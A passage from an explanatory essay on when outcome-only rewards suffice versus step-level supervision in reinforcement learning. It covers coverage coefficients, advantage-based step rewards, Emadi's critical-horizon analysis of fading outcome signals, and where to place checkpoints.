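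Suppose a task has ten decisions with two options each. The recorded attempts chose at random, and the new strategy always takes the better option. At every decision the ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so C is 2. For whole attempts, the ratio is 1 / 0.5¹⁰ = 1,024, and with 50 decisions it is over 10¹⁵. Many earlier analyses depended on the ratio for whole attempts. Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough, and that the number of examples grows at most in proportion to

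H³ × C / ε²

where H is the number of steps and ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best strategy. If the records never include a step, such as a drug that a hospital never gave, C is infinite and no number of outcomes will show whether the step would have helped. Step labels on the same records wouldn't show it either.

Language models are a difficult case. For a model that writes one token at a time, the situation is all the text so far, so two solutions that start differently never reach the same situation later. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C then becomes essentially the ratio for whole attempts. To get the smaller ratio, a developer would have to treat different texts as the same situation, for instance when they leave the same equation to solve.

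A pass-or-fail verdict can count as a sum of step scores if the last step gets the whole score and every other step gets zero. The description of the last situation then has to include any earlier mistake that affects the verdict, so different attempts are again less likely to share a situation.

### Scoring a step by the change it makes

Jia and colleagues also examined step scores that developers derive from outcomes by restarting attempts partway through. They recommend the advantage function:

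advantage of a step = chance of success after the step − chance of success before it

These chances are for a reference solver that finishes the attempt. Suppose it starts with a 60% chance of success. Route X raises this to 80%, and the second step doesn't change it. Route Y lowers it to 50%, because the reference solver often makes a mistake at the next step. A better solver could take the right second step on Route Y and be certain to succeed.

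| | Chance after step 1 | Chance after step 2 | Sum of chances | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route X | 80% | 80% | 160 | 20 + 0 = 20 |
| Route Y | 50% | 100% | 150 | −10 + 50 = 40 |

Rewarding the chances themselves favours the worse route, X. Rewarding the advantages favours route Y, because a route's advantages add up to its final chance minus its starting chance, and both routes have the same starting chance.

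Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding each step by its advantage, meaning how much it changes a reference solver's chance of success, leads to the best strategy for any reference solver. They also constructed a task in which rewarding steps by the chance of success itself does not. VinePPO uses these changes, while Math-Shepherd's soft labels are the chances themselves. Math-Shepherd's step rewards still helped, so using the chances doesn't always mislead training.

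### What a polynomial factor can cost

A polynomial factor is mild by the standards of theory, but H³ is 1,000 for 10 steps, 8,000 for 20 and a million for 100. These are upper limits, and the actual factor may be far lower. Guo's ratio of 6.7 for 20 steps is well below the limit of 8,000, so the two results are compatible, as the thesis points out.

A simple example, adapted from a task in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), shows that some of the extra data is unavoidable. Ten decisions each have a good option, which passes its step 60% of the time, and a bad option, which passes 40% of the time. With a mark on every step, the learner has to detect a gap of 20 percentage points. If there is instead only one verdict, and its chance of being a pass is the average of the ten step chances, changing one decision moves that chance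 by only 2 points. Detecting a gap one-tenth as large takes about 100 times as many attempts, even though the coverage coefficient is only 2.

A developer whose program checks answers automatically may be able to generate 100 times as many attempts, but the eye team at Moorfields could not have found that many more patients.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, extended the analysis to learners that collect their own data by trying things. With good coverage, outcomes were again almost as informative as step scores. But they also constructed two-step tasks in which learning from outcomes takes exponentially more attempts. If the scoring formula has d unknown quantities, the number of attempts grows roughly with d² for step scores and exponentially with d for outcomes. Coverage must be very poor in these tasks, since otherwise their first result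 would apply. Step scores still work because a learner can exploit the simple formula behind them.

The main results differ in what they ask the learner to do and in what they assume:

| Source | Task | Main assumption | Extra examples without step labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* | Give the right final answer | The same rule produces every step | At worst, in proportion to the number of steps |
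| Guo | Judge whether a solution is right | Different reasoning can give the same answers | About n / ln n times as many |
| Jia and colleagues | Find a good strategy in recorded attempts | The records cover each step | At most a polynomial factor |
| Chen and colleagues, two-step tasks | Find a good strategy by trying | The scoring formula has many unknowns | Exponentially many |

None of these figures accounts for the difficulty of optimisation. The limit Song and colleagues found for training on rare passes concerns the noise in each update, so a different training method might avoid it.

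### How the outcome signal fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, asks how many final results it takes to find out whether one particular step was good or bad. The model sorts the state of the work after each step into grades, such as "on track" and "off track". Later steps can change the grade, so the final results of a good step and a bad one become more alike. If at most a share η of the difference survives each step, the number of results needed is at least about

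1 / (η^(steps remaining) × Δ²)

where Δ² measures the difference immediately after the step in question.

If each later step switches the grade 5% of the time, in either direction, then η = (1 − 2 × 0.05)² = 0.81. Judging a step 10 places before the end takes about 8 times as many results as judging the last step, and judging one 20 places before the end takes about 68 times as many.

The same formula gives a critical horizon, the furthest distance from the end at which a given number of results, N, can still reveal whether a step was good:

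critical horizon ≈ ln(N × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million results and Δ² = 0.1, the horizon is about 109 steps if η is 0.9 but only 32 if η is 0.7. Doubling the number of results adds only about seven steps in the first case and two in the second. Making several attempts from the same point also has limited value because their results tend to be correlated. If the correlation is 0.1, even an unlimited number of attempts is no more useful than ten independent ones.

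Emadi explains that this exponential growth doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues, because in this setting the coverage coefficient itself grows exponentially with length.

The fading signal also means an early step has less effect on the outcome. In the example with two grades, being off track 40 steps before the end lowers the chance of finishing on track by only about 1.5 percentage points. A developer who cares only about the final result loses little by leaving that step uncorrected. But the step may still matter for its own sake, as with the unsafe decisions that came before correct diagnoses in the hospital cases.

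Early steps also become easier to judge as later ones improve. If the switching rate falls from 5% to 1%, η rises to 0.96 and the critical horizon becomes about five times as long. A developer might therefore start by making the last steps reliable.

### Where to place inspections

A checkpoint, where a person or a test marks the work so far, gives the learner a fresh signal about the steps just before it. Emadi shows that if the signal fades at the same rate throughout, equal spacing is best for the step that is hardest to judge. With a horizon of 32 steps, checkpoints after steps 25, 50 and 75 would be enough for a 100-step process. If the rate varies, each checkpoint should be as far from the last as the amount of data allows, which puts checkpoints closer together where the signal fades quickly. To keep the amount of data manageable, the number of checkpoints has to grow almost in proportion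 to the length of the process.

A small difference in η can determine whether a process needs a checkpoint. Emadi gives the example of a chip factory with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, the horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one checkpoint. If η is 0.90, the horizon is 72 stages, so the final test is enough. The factory can estimate η by recording how often wafers move from one quality grade to another between stages.

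Developers then have to decide how to combine the marks. If each of 100 steps is right 99% of the time, a solution has 99 right steps on average, but only 37% of solutions get every step right (0.99¹⁰⁰). As with rubrics, adding up the marks can reward solutions that fail. Emadi suggests starting with the sum, which is easier to learn from, and gradually changing to a reward that requires every step to be right.
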